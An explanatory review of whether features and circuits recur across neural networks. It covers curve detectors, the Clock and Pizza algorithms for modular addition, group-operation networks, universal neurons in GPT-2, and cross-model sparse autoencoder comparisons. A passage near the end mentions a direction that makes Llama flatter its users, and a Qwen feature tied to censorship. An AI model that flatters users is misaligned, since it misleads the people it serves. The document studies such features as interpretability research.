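# Testing whether features and circuits recur across neural networks before generalizing interpretability claims

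## What does it mean for a feature or circuit to be universal?

Universality is the hypothesis that different artificial neural networks learn similar features and circuits when they learn similar tasks. It matters most in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a trained network produces its outputs. That work is slow, and researchers mostly do it on one network at a time. Universality would let them apply much of what they find in one network to others, instead of starting afresh with each one.

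A neural network consists of many units, called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies each output of the previous layer by a number called a weight, adds up the results, and uses the sum to compute its own output, called its activation. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them over many examples until the network's outputs are good. The starting weights depend on a number called the seed, so two training runs that differ only in their seed end with different weights, even if the finished networks score equally well.

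A trained neural network is a working program that nobody wrote. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024), a review of the field, describes reverse engineering as the attempt to specify a network's computation completely, perhaps as explicitly as pseudocode (an informal sketch of a computer program). Researchers usually call the parts they find "features" and "circuits".

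A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as a curved edge at a certain angle. Sometimes a single neuron tracks a feature, but often neurons and features don't match one to one. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They therefore define a feature more broadly, as a direction in the space of a layer's activations, meaning a weighted mix of neurons. A circuit is a group of features in a network, and the weights between them, that carries out an identifiable computation. In a simple InceptionV1 circuit for cars, a neuron detects windows at the top of its patch of the image and wheels at the bottom.

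### The three claims of *Zoom In*

After spending thousands of hours studying individual neurons, Olah and his co-authors made three claims: that features are the fundamental units of neural networks, that weights connect features into circuits that people can study rigorously, and that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". They called all three speculative and compared them to the three claims Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, the last of which was badly wrong.

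Researchers can test claims about features and circuits within a single network, but testing universality requires comparing networks, and Olah and colleagues had much less evidence of that kind. Their best example was the curve detector, a neuron that responds to curved lines at a particular orientation. The evidence for curve detectors in InceptionV1 is strong. Images generated to excite the neuron as much as possible show curves. When the researchers rotated a curve, one detector gradually stopped responding and the next in the family started. They also set the weights by hand, following their account of the circuit, and the result behaved much like the original. They then found curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, image classifiers with quite different designs.

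Their other case, the high-low frequency detector, was less obvious in advance. It responds when one side of its patch of the image has a fine, busy pattern (high frequency) and the other side is smooth or coarse (low frequency). It helps find the edges of objects, such as a hummingbird's sharply focused feathers against a blurred background. The detector appeared in the same four networks. A couple of such low-level features also appeared in networks trained on Places365, a collection of photographs of scenes, instead of the more usual ImageNet.

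Olah and colleagues described this evidence as anecdotal, which seems fair. It covers a few image classifiers and a couple of families of features, all from early layers, where similarity is least surprising because researchers already accepted that the first layer of such networks learns much the same striped edge filters every time. Earlier work had also found neurons in different networks whose activations were highly correlated, but importantly different features can have correlated activations. For example, a detector for fur texture and a detector for dog bodies will fire on many of the same photographs. To prove universality, Olah and colleagues wanted researchers to characterise several features carefully and show that those features, and not merely correlated ones, form in many models. To extend this to circuits, researchers would have to find matching features over several layers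 of several models and show the same structure of weights between them.

A follow-up article from the same project, *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), partly addressed this. The researchers found the detectors at similar depths in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, between 29% and 33% of the way through each network. They also broke down the weights feeding into the detectors. In InceptionV1, those weights fell into two groups, one from neurons that respond to high frequencies in general and one from neurons that respond to low frequencies. Each group excited the detector on one side and inhibited it on the other. The same two groups appeared in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50. This is evidence about a circuit, which is better than evidence that individual neurons resemble each other. However, it covers only one feature and one step between layers, and the researchers judged the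 similarity largely by looking at pictures.

Olah put the point more firmly in a 2021 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*. He compared networks to animals with similar anatomies and said he found the recurrence of circuits more remarkable than the recurrence of features.

### Has anyone found the same feature in an animal?

*Zoom In* suggested a much harder test, in which researchers would use an artificial network to predict an unknown feature and then find it in a brain. The paper said that success would be "extremely strong evidence" for universality. Finding curve detectors in artificial networks didn't meet this standard, because biologists already believed that animal brains contain them. Some neuroscientists had told the authors that high-low frequency detectors might be a candidate.

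Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, came close to running this test without setting out to. They recorded thousands of neurons in the visual cortex of mice viewing photographs and trained a model to predict each neuron's response. For each neuron, they used the model to generate 20 images that should all excite it strongly but differ from one another as much as possible. When they showed such images to the same mice, the neurons responded at about 75% of the level that their single best image produced, compared with a predicted 85%.

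For many neurons, these images split the field of view into two parts. One could contain any crop from a preferred texture, while the other needed a fixed pattern. Roughly three quarters of 1,200 randomly chosen neurons favoured finer detail in the texture part than in the fixed part. Ding and colleagues note that this "closely parallels" the high-low frequency detectors in artificial networks.

That supports the 2020 suggestion, but it is not a confirmed prediction, because the search was open-ended and the researchers drew the parallel when discussing their results. The neurons' tolerance for different crops of a texture was also not part of the original description. The evidence comes only from mice, and much of the frequency analysis used the predictive model, which is itself an artificial network. The team did not show that mice build these neurons from separate high-frequency and low-frequency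 parts, as the image classifiers do. The resemblance is therefore in what the neurons respond to, and there is little evidence yet about whether their circuits are similar.

### What depends on the answer

Olah and colleagues thought that circuits research would have to change, but would not collapse, if universality were false. If universality held in its strongest sense, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and look for its entries in each new model. If it were mostly false, they would do better to focus on a handful of models that matter to society and hope that those models stop changing every year. If the truth were in between, some lessons would transfer between models, and researchers would have to learn others from scratch.

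In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) argue that universality matters in practice because it affects whether to study small networks at all, which are far easier to take apart than large ones. If the same features and circuits recur in large networks, studying small ones also helps explain the large ones. If not, small networks may still teach some general principles, but they argue that the field should shift towards automated methods that work directly on the models people care about.

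Chughtai and colleagues split the hypothesis into two versions, and much of the later argument depends on this distinction. Strong universality is the claim that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Weak universality is the claim that models share underlying principles, but that each model implements them in somewhat arbitrary features and circuits. If only the weak version holds, researchers could still apply a general explanation from one network to another, but they couldn't assume that a particular feature will be present in both. After tests on a family of small mathematical tasks, Chughtai and colleagues sided with the weak version.

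### Similar in what respect, and across what change?

"The same circuit" can mean several things. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) distinguish four levels of description at which two networks might match.

| Level | What has to match | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Behaviour: the outputs for given inputs | Two language models predict the same next word |
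| Algorithmic | The steps of the computation | Networks trained to sort strings all learn one sorting method |
| Representational | The information that the activations contain | Every network keeps track of a word's position in the text |
| Implementation | The job that an individual component does | Each network has a neuron specialised for French text |

A match at one level does not guarantee a match at the next. Two sorting programs that return identical lists have the same function, but their algorithms differ if one repeatedly swaps neighbouring items and the other splits the list, sorts the halves and merges them. Two programs could also use the same algorithm but store their intermediate results in different places. Gurnee and colleagues add that similarity at any level usually comes in degrees, from exact equivalence to a shared general pattern.

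A claim of universality also has to name an axis of variation, meaning whatever differs between the networks. Gurnee and colleagues group the possibilities into changes to the model, the data and the training:

- **Seed:** several copies of one language model, each from a different random start.
- **Size:** GPT2-small against GPT2-medium.
- **Architecture:** AlexNet against ResNetV2-50.
- **Data:** photographs of scenes against ImageNet.
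- **Training method:** the same network with and without a penalty on large weights.

In their own study they changed only the seed. They assumed this was the smallest change available, so the similarity they measured would be a rough upper limit on the similarity under larger changes. *Zoom In* compared vision networks with different architectures and, to some extent, different data, but its measurements were much looser. A finding that holds under one kind of change may not hold under another, so a claim that a feature is universal is hard to assess until someone specifies which changes it has held under.

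### An example: the Clock algorithm

It is hard to settle such questions with image classifiers because nobody fully understands how one works. Researchers have therefore turned to tasks small enough to understand fully. A common choice is modular addition, where sums wrap round at a fixed number, as hours do on a clock.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to add pairs of numbers, with sums that wrap around to 0 at 113. The network saw 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs in training and learned to answer nearly all the rest correctly. The team then reverse engineered the network and found the method it used, which Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) later named the Clock algorithm in *The Clock and the Pizza*.

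A 12-hour clock is an example. Each hour is 30°, so 10 o'clock is at 300° and adding 3 hours means adding 90°. The sum is 390°, which is 30° past a full turn, so the answer is 1 o'clock.

The network has no angles to add directly. It turns each number into the cosine and sine of its angle, which are the coordinates of a point on a circle, and combines them with identities from school trigonometry:

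cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

With A = 300° and B = 90°, these give 0.87 and 0.5, the coordinates of the point at 30°. The network then gives every possible answer a score, called a logit, which is highest when the answer's angle matches that of the sum. On the 12-hour clock, the answer 1 would score cos 0° = 1, its neighbour 2 would score cos 30° = 0.87, and 7, on the opposite side, would score −1.

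With 113 numbers on one circle, the best wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. The network solves this by using several circles at once. Each has its own frequency, which is the number of times the sequence from 0 to 112 goes around the circle before it returns to the start. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the right one. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990. Only the right answer still has a high score when the scores from all the circles are added together.

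Nanda and colleagues found that their network relied on five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. They tested this directly by removing parts of the logits. Removing any of the five frequencies made performance much worse, while removing everything else cut the loss (the measure of error that training is meant to reduce) by 70%.

They also trained four more networks with the same design and different seeds. All four used the Clock algorithm, but with different frequencies. One relied on 2, 9, 19 and 31, another on 40, 44 and 53, and no frequency appears in more than two of the five networks. The five networks therefore match in behaviour and algorithm, but a neuron tuned to frequency 14 in the original has no exact counterpart in the others. Strong universality, read literally, fails here even though only the seed changed, while the results support weak universality. Universality at the representational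 level is harder to judge, because any one of these frequencies is enough to distinguish all 113 numbers, so the networks arguably hold the same information in different features.

In their work on the Clock, an algorithm for modular addition, Nanda and colleagues got broadly consistent results when they varied the number of layers, the amount of training data and the modulus. But they tested only similar small transformers, and Zhong and colleagues soon found closely related networks that solve the task by another method, which they named the Pizza algorithm.

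## Do networks trained on the same small task learn the same algorithm?

Some researchers have tested how widely the Clock algorithm applies by changing the task, and two teams then disagreed about how the resulting networks worked. Others, like Zhong and colleagues, kept modular addition and changed the network. Later work argues that the Clock and Pizza algorithms are much more alike than they first seemed.

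### From adding numbers to shuffling cards

The numbers used in modular addition form a group, which is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two into a third and a way to undo each one. Another group is S5, the 120 ways to rearrange five cards. Two rearrangements are combined by doing one and then the other, and unlike in addition, the order matters. Chughtai and colleagues trained small networks on various groups. Given elements a and b, the network had to output their combination, ab.

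They proposed that the networks use representation theory, a branch of mathematics that describes groups with matrices. In this sense, a representation (written ρ) assigns a matrix to each element so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined element. The algorithm has three steps:

1. Turn the inputs into matrices, ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them to get ρ(ab).
3. For each possible answer c, multiply the result by the matrix that undoes c, and add up the numbers on the diagonal. This sum, called the trace, is the logit for c.

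If c is the right answer, undoing it cancels ab, and the trace is as large as possible. For example, one representation of S5 uses matrices whose trace is the number of cards that end up where they started. That number is five if c is right and at most three if c is wrong. The networks usually learned a more compact version of this representation, in which every trace is lower by one.

The Clock is a special case in which the matrices rotate points around a circle. Their trace is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), where w is the angle between neighbouring numbers. This is twice the Clock's logit. Each frequency corresponds to a separate representation.

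Chughtai and colleagues tested networks on seven mathematical groups: two of modular addition, two of the symmetries of polygons and three of rearrangements. For each group, they trained a transformer and a simpler network with one hidden layer, using four seeds, and reported that all the networks learned the same algorithm. They looked most closely at one network trained on S5, the group of rearrangements of five objects. The traces of two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in its logits, and removing the rest of the logits' variation did not affect its loss. When they removed the larger representation's matrix for the product of the two inputs, ρ(ab), from the hidden layer, the loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing at random.

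However, which representations the networks learned varied from run to run. Across 50 seeds on S5, most networks learned two, but some learned more. The order in which they appeared during training also varied, although a very simple one, which only tracks whether a rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps, consistently came first. Chughtai and colleagues had expected that networks would tend to learn representations with smaller matrices, but networks often learned larger ones, and they learned one of two representations with 4×4 matrices much more often than the other. Because of this variation, the researchers accepted only weak universality.

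### Two accounts of the same networks

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) used the same set-up to train 128 networks on S5 and 100 on S6 (rearrangements of six cards), but came to a different conclusion. They found no sign that the networks multiplied matrices, except in the trivial case of odd and even numbers of swaps.

In their account, the networks break the problem into simpler questions. Suppose someone shuffles five cards twice. One question is whether the first card ends up last. The first shuffle moves that card to some position, and the second shuffle moves the card in some position to last place. The answer is yes only if those two positions are the same. A neuron can check this by adding two numbers. The first shuffle contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on the position, and the second contributes the negative of the number for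 its position. The sum is zero only if the positions match. There are 25 such questions, one for each pairing of a card with a final position, and together the answers identify the overall rearrangement.

The rearrangements that put a particular card in a particular place form a coset. More generally, a coset is the set you get by combining one fixed element with every member of a subgroup, a smaller group inside the larger one. Stander and colleagues found that more than 99% of neurons responded more uniformly within the cosets of some subgroup than across the whole group, and most responded almost identically within each coset. Removing the neurons that didn't fit this pattern left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S5 networks. Reversing the sign of one input's contribution, so that the numbers no longer cancelled, cut accuracy to zero, but reversing both left it at 100%.

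Stander and colleagues argue that the networks count the cosets that ab and c have in common. In the card example, that means counting the cards that both rearrangements put in the same place. The trace gives the same count, which would explain why the logits looked like traces. We therefore can't tell from the logits alone which method a network uses.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, trained 100 more networks on S5 and found that both teams had described individual neurons correctly. Each neuron drew on a single representation, whose matrices move points around in space, and was also roughly constant on cosets. Together, these facts imply that the networks had learned small sets of points that the matrices only swap with one another. For rearrangements of four cards, one such set is the corners of a tetrahedron.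 Wu and colleagues used these sets to derive how the neurons combine to produce the answer, which neither earlier account had explained.

Their account also explains the odd finding that networks learn one of the two representations with 4×4 matrices more often than the other. The more common one needs a set of only 5 points, and a complete circuit for it takes 25 neurons, while the rarer one needs 10 points and 100 neurons.

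To compare the explanations, Wu and colleagues turned each into a program that computes a guaranteed minimum accuracy for a network without trying every input. The program based on their own explanation took about a third as long as trying every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. The program based on cosets gave no guarantee for any network. This is not strong evidence against the coset explanation, because turning an informal explanation into a program involves choices, some of which may have been too pessimistic. But Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander's interventions on a network that they knew the coset explanation could not describe, and got similar results. Those interventions are therefore only weak evidence for the coset explanation.

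Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of their networks. Many of the others lacked some neurons the full circuit needs or combined them inconsistently, even though the networks differed only in their random seed. Networks seem able to share the properties of individual neurons without sharing the whole circuit.

### The Pizza algorithm

Zhong and colleagues also used modular addition, with 59 numbers, and compared two one-layer transformers that differed in attention, the mechanism by which a transformer combines information from different parts of its input. Model B had ordinary attention, which computes how much weight to give each part, while Model A used constant weights. The Clock has to multiply the coordinates of one number by those of the other, and ordinary attention provides a way to do that. With constant attention, Model A could only add the two points before passing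 them on.

Adding turns out to be enough. Both models place the numbers on circles, as in the Clock, but Model A then uses the midpoint between a and b:

midpoint = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The part in brackets is a direction at half the angle of the sum. The factor in front sets the midpoint's distance from the centre, and a negative factor puts the midpoint on the opposite side. So the midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, like a cut across a pizza.

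To recover the sum, the network has to double the angle. This also makes the two ends of the line equivalent, since directions 180° apart become 360° apart. It can do this approximately with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and absolute values are easy to build from ReLU neurons, which output zero whenever their input is negative. The logit for answer c is then:

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

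The second factor is the Clock's logit. The first depends on how far apart a and b are, which makes no difference in the Clock. A 12-hour clock shows the effect:

| Sum | Direction of midpoint | Pizza logit for the right answer | Clock logit for the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 + 1 = 1 | 15° | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| 6 + 7 = 1 | 195° | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| 10 + 3 = 1 | 15° | 0.26 | 1.00 |
| 1 + 7 = 8 | None | 0.00 | 1.00 |

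The last sum fails because 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is also the centre, so the network can't tell the two pairs apart even though their sums differ. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still get weak logits. Using several circles helps because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not nearly opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues left Model A with one circle, its accuracy was 32.8%. With three circles, Model A reached 91.4% and Model B reached 100%.

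The Pizza formula fits Model A well. For each of its three main circles, it explained about 99% of the variance in the logits, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. Zhong and colleagues also devised two measures to classify networks automatically:

- **Gradient symmetricity** is how similarly a logit responds to small changes in the two inputs. It should be high for the Pizza, which simply adds them. Model A scored 99.37% and Model B 33.36%.
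- **Distance irrelevance** is how much the right answer's logit still varies among pairs that are the same distance apart, relative to its variation over all pairs. It should be low for the Pizza. Model A scored 0.17 and Model B 0.85.

These scores identify Model A as the Pizza and Model B as the Clock, although one sentence in the paper swaps them.

The researchers then trained many networks whose attention was a blend of constant and ordinary. The networks tended to learn the Pizza algorithm when attention was mostly constant and the Clock algorithm when it was mostly ordinary, with a fairly sharp switch between the two. In wider networks, the switch came at a higher share of ordinary attention. After several tries, the researchers also found a very wide network that learned the Pizza with fully ordinary attention. They suggested that some networks use the Clock on some circles and the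 Pizza on others.

Most of their networks fitted neither description. Of the one-layer transformers that learned the task perfectly, only 34.31% arranged the numbers in circles, compared with 9.95%, 11.55% and 6.08% of those with two, three and four layers. Some of the rest placed the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve, and Zhong and colleagues left these for future study. Their threshold for circularity was strict, so some of the excluded networks may have been nearly circular. Still, the excluded networks are arguably a bigger problem for universality than the Pizza, because nobody had worked out what they were doing.

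### Are the Clock and the Pizza the same?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that these networks all follow one abstract algorithm, which resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder narrows the answer down to a coset, the set of numbers that share that remainder, and only one number in the range is in both cosets.

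This doesn't work directly with 59 numbers, because 59 is prime. McCracken and colleagues therefore define approximate cosets, sets of numbers close together on one of the network's circles. In their account, a first-layer neuron responds when the answer falls within such a set. Neurons for other frequencies respond to different sets, and only the right answer gets strong support from neurons at every frequency.

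They proved that the number of frequencies needed for a clear answer grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the networks they trained followed this pattern. They also found that the input to a first-layer neuron is usually close to the sum of a simple wave in a and a simple wave in b with the same frequency. This held in Clock networks, Pizza networks and networks without attention. In networks with one to four layers and across many training settings, they could often replace neurons with fitted waves without losing accuracy, although the later layers of transformers also needed waves in a + b.

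This is good evidence that the networks have a lot in common, but the abstract algorithm specifies only which sets of numbers neurons respond to, not how a network computes those responses. McCracken and colleagues accept that Clock and Pizza circuits could both implement it. They also conjecture that the algorithm extends to all groups, since Stander and colleagues found exact cosets in networks trained on rearrangements, but they did not test the groups that fall between modular addition and rearrangements.

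Much the same team goes further in a second paper, *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025). They argue that the Clock, as Zhong described it, does not arise naturally. They downloaded a Pizza network and a Clock network that Zhong's team had trained. In each, they took all the first-layer neurons with the same frequency and plotted their combined inputs for every pair of numbers. If the Clock network had already added the angles, the points should have formed a circle. Instead, the points from both networks formed a disc, the shape that the Pizza's midpoints make.

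They explain this with the two waves that each neuron receives. If the waves are in step in every neuron, the points form a disc. If the waves are independent, the points form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, which encodes the positions of a and b separately. Neither case can produce the Clock's circle. A network without attention that received the two numbers side by side did produce a torus. Since a disc is a flattened torus, the team treats all these networks as variations on one solution.

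To see whether this held more widely, they trained networks of four designs (703 in total according to the main text, but 703 of each design according to an appendix). For each neuron, they recorded which pair of numbers activated it most. If a neuron's two waves are in step, the two numbers should be equal, and in both kinds of transformer they usually were, or nearly so. The team compared the patterns using a statistical distance that is zero for identical distributions. The distance was 0.02 to 0.03 between the two transformers, but 0.17 to 0.21 between either of them and the network that received the numbers side by side. The difference between the transformers was still statistically significant.

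Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also recalculated Zhong's two measures. They found that the two transformers' scores overlapped and that neither measure could always distinguish them. They think the measures only detect whether the two waves are in step. But they report a distance between the transformers of 0.775 on gradient symmetricity and about 0.21 on distance irrelevance. The first figure is hard to reconcile with their statement that the two are "very close to each other under all metrics". They also report that a few first-layer neurons in the transformers with ordinary attention respond to a wave in a + b, the kind of signal the Clock would produce.

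It therefore seems established that the two kinds of transformer have very similar first layers, and that Zhong and colleagues' picture of two separate algorithms was too simple. The claim that the Clock never occurs is less secure, because a shared shape in the first layer does not show that the rest of the computation is the same, and the differences that Zhong and colleagues measured in the logits remain.

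Work from 2026 has not settled the question. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) still uses distance irrelevance to separate the two algorithms. Its networks scored between 0.976 and 0.990 across all seeds and learning rules, well outside the Pizza range, though on Moisescu-Pareja's reading this would only show that their waves were out of phase. The paper also found that a good fit is weak evidence for either algorithm, because each algorithm's mathematical building blocks explained 81% of the variance in artificial data from the other. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes two-layer networks as taking a majority vote across frequencies, which is broadly compatible with McCracken's account.

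In *Beyond Neural Collapse*, Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026) offer a theory of why the circles form. In their account, the output weights form a circle first and the input numbers then line up with them, because a circle incurs a smaller penalty for large weights than a higher-dimensional arrangement does. They call the circle a robust regularity and cite Zhong's study among others, although most of Zhong's networks did not meet that study's own standard for circularity.

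Whether the Clock and the Pizza count as the same algorithm depends partly on the level of description. Both place numbers on circles and combine several frequencies. That description may be enough to know what to look for in a new network, but it is not enough to predict how a network will fail. When Zhong and colleagues left each model with a single circle, Model A's accuracy fell to zero for numbers at certain distances from each other, while Model B's accuracy did not depend on distance.

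## How much do language models share?

Nobody has reverse engineered a whole language model, so researchers can't compare two of them as closely as they compared networks that do modular addition. They compare neurons, features or circuits instead, and how much the models seem to share depends heavily on which of these they compare.

### Few neurons recur

Gurnee and colleagues, who varied only the seed, looked for matching neurons in five copies of GPT-2 medium, a language model with 98,304 neurons. The procedure had four steps:

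1. Run all five models on 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and record every neuron's activations.
2. Take a neuron in the first model, compute its correlation with every neuron in another model, and keep the highest value.
3. Replace the neurons in each layer of the other model with random mixtures of those neurons, and find the highest correlation again. This is the baseline.
4. Subtract the baseline from the best match, and average the result over the other four models. This is the neuron's excess correlation.

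A high correlation means little without a baseline, because with almost 100,000 candidates, many neurons will correlate fairly well with at least one. The random mixtures contain much the same information as the neurons, but no mixture corresponds to a single unit of the network. If a neuron matches a mixture as well as it matches any real neuron, the other model may contain the same information without having a neuron for it. For example, a neuron with a best match of 0.8 has an excess correlation of 0.6 if its baseline is 0.2, but only 0.3 if its baseline is 0.5.

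Gurnee and colleagues counted a neuron as universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5. Only 1,253 neurons in GPT-2 medium passed, or about 1.3%, compared with 1.26% in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT-2 small. The researchers suggest that larger models may have fewer universal neurons. But Pythia-160M is about as small as GPT-2 small, so size can't be the whole explanation.

They also say there is "no principled threshold" for universality. A percentage of universal neurons means little without its threshold, because the choice affects the result a lot. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on five GPT-2 small models with three thresholds. Late in training, 11.33% of neurons were universal at a threshold of 0.4, 5.71% at 0.5 and 2.41% at 0.6.

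Nandan and colleagues also report that switching off the universal neurons changed the models' predictions far more than switching off all the others. This would make the universal neurons very important, but it is surprising because it implies that the models barely need the others, which make up more than 90% of their neurons. The effect was much larger in the first layer than elsewhere, so a few early neurons may account for much of it.

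The universal neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found were mostly easy to interpret. The most common type responds to one particular word or part of a word. Some respond to a letter of the alphabet and to tokens that begin with it, and 18 of the 26 letters had such a neuron. Others respond to the previous token, to a position in the text, to grammatical features such as plurals, or to a topic, such as places in Canada. Many had near duplicates in the same model.

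Broader patterns recurred much more reliably than individual neurons. Some neurons raise the probability of a related set of next tokens, such as years, while others lower it. In all five copies of GPT-2 medium, neurons that raise probabilities became more common after about halfway through the layers, and neurons that lower them predominated in the last layers. Five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters showed largely the same pattern. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) similarly found "an astonishing degree of universality" in the large-scale structure of four small models with different seeds, along with smaller, unexplained differences.

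Two language models may have more than 1% to 5% of their features in common. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, as the cat-and-car neuron in InceptionV1 does. Two models could both represent legal language, for example, but spread it over different combinations of neurons, and comparing single neurons would miss the similarity. Gurnee and colleagues take their low figures as evidence that individual neurons are the wrong unit for studying most of what a network does.

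### More features recur, but the method matters

Researchers have therefore turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a second network trained to rebuild a model's activations from a large set of features, only a few of which can be active at once. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept, even if the model spreads that concept over many neurons.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, used SAEs to compare Pythia-160M, a transformer, with a similarly small Mamba model. Mamba models have no attention, and instead carry information forward in a running state that each new token updates. For each Pythia feature, the researchers found the Mamba feature whose activations correlated with it most strongly over a million tokens. They then repeated this with two easier comparisons:

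| Pythia-160M features compared with | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Features from a Mamba model | 0.74 |
| Features from a Pythia-160M with another seed | 0.76 |
| Features from a second SAE on the same Pythia-160M | 0.81 |

The bottom row shows that even two SAEs trained on the same model disagree somewhat, so nobody should expect a perfect match between models. Changing the architecture seems to reduce similarity only slightly more than changing the seed does. When the researchers compared neurons instead, they found almost no similarity.

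However, each figure is the best match among hundreds of thousands of candidates, and the Mamba model has twice as many layers as Pythia and so twice as many candidates, which may have made the architectures look slightly more alike. The two models also shared training data and a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. The strongest matches were mostly simple features that respond to a single token, while more complex features tended to match less well, so a feature for commas is much more likely to recur than one for, say, a style of argument.

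Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, asked whether different models also arrange their features in the same way. Two models might use different directions for "king" and "queen", but the relation between those directions could still be similar. They paired features by correlation, then compared the arrangements with measures that ignore rotation. For middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, two Google models, the feature spaces scored 0.70 on one measure of alignment, compared with 0.009 for random pairs. They scored only 0.195 on a stricter measure based on the distances between individual features, though random pairs scored close to zero.

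These scores cover a selected minority of features. Lan and colleagues removed pairs that responded mainly to tokens such as punctuation, pairs whose top tokens had no keyword in common, and cases where several features matched the same one. This typically left about 20% of the pairs. They also compared only models with the same tokenizer, mostly from the same family. They concluded that language models learn "weakly universal" features, and many others with no counterpart.

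Both studies trained an SAE for each model and matched the features afterwards. The strongest recent results come from training one set of features for several models at once. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson et al., 2026) did this for four models of about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families, all with different tokenizers. Each model had its own encoder and decoder to translate its activations into the shared features and back. The shared features reconstructed the activations almost as well as separate SAEs did, explaining 96.6% as much of the variance.

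The researchers then froze the shared features and added new models by training only an encoder and decoder for each. One was a Qwen model that uses a different kind of attention in three quarters of its layers, a much harder test than comparing two seeds of GPT-2. The shared features reconstructed its activations about 97% as well as its own SAE did.

This still doesn't show that the models share nearly all their features. The SAE was trained to make the same features work in every model, so some of the overlap is built in. When the 128 most active features for a token were selected separately for each model, about 59 were common to all four. Ognev and colleagues also measured how strongly each feature responds to its concept and how strongly it affects the output. Across models, these scores had average correlations of only 0.52 and 0.48. They conclude that a shared feature can have a similar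 meaning in two models but be used in partly different ways.

Kim, Mun and Han reached a similar result in *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026). They translated the activations of four models into a common space and trained a single SAE there, without labels showing which model each activation came from. For the same input, any two models had about 24 of their 32 active features in common. The overlap was just as high for an OLMo model left out of the SAE's training. Some of this overlap may come from the translation step, which makes the models' activations more similar before the SAE processes them.

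A method for finding shared features can miss the ones that differ. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B using a crosscoder, a type of SAE that learns one set of features for two models. An ordinary crosscoder tends to learn shared features because they help reconstruct both models' activations. On artificial data with known features, it learned single-model features later than shared ones, so they reserved some features for each model alone.

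The new method found a Qwen feature that controls censorship and support for Chinese government narratives, and a Llama feature for claims of American superiority. An ordinary crosscoder missed the Llama feature and found only one version of the Qwen feature, which was less exclusive to Qwen. The new method has the opposite bias, toward finding differences, because it sets aside space for them in advance. It also produced more false alarms in most of the tests on artificial data. But the two models also have a lot in common. A direction that makes Llama flatter its users had a very similar effect on Qwen when translated through the shared features.

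These differences matter especially for safety work, because a researcher who checks a new model only for features already known from other models could miss the ones that make it behave differently.

### The same circuit, built from different heads

A shared feature doesn't imply a shared circuit, so researchers have to compare circuits separately. In language models, most researchers have compared attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information from earlier tokens to later ones.

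The simplest well-studied example is the induction head, which continues a pattern that has already appeared. If a text contains "Harry Potter" and later "Harry" again, the head finds the token that followed the first "Harry" and raises the probability of "Potter". This usually takes two heads. The first copies information about each token to the token after it, so "Potter" carries a record that it followed "Harry". The second, the induction head, searches for that record and copies "Potter".

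Wang and colleagues found a similar circuit in Mamba, which has no attention heads. One difference was that Mamba often stores information about a token only when it reaches the next one. Induction is therefore a good candidate for a circuit that recurs across architectures, but only at the level of the algorithm, since the components differ.

A more complex circuit handles indirect object identification. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should predict "Mary". Researchers first mapped this circuit in GPT-2 small, and Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, describe it in three steps:

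1. Some heads, including induction heads, detect that "John" appears twice.
2. Inhibition heads use this to steer later heads away from "John".
3. Mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

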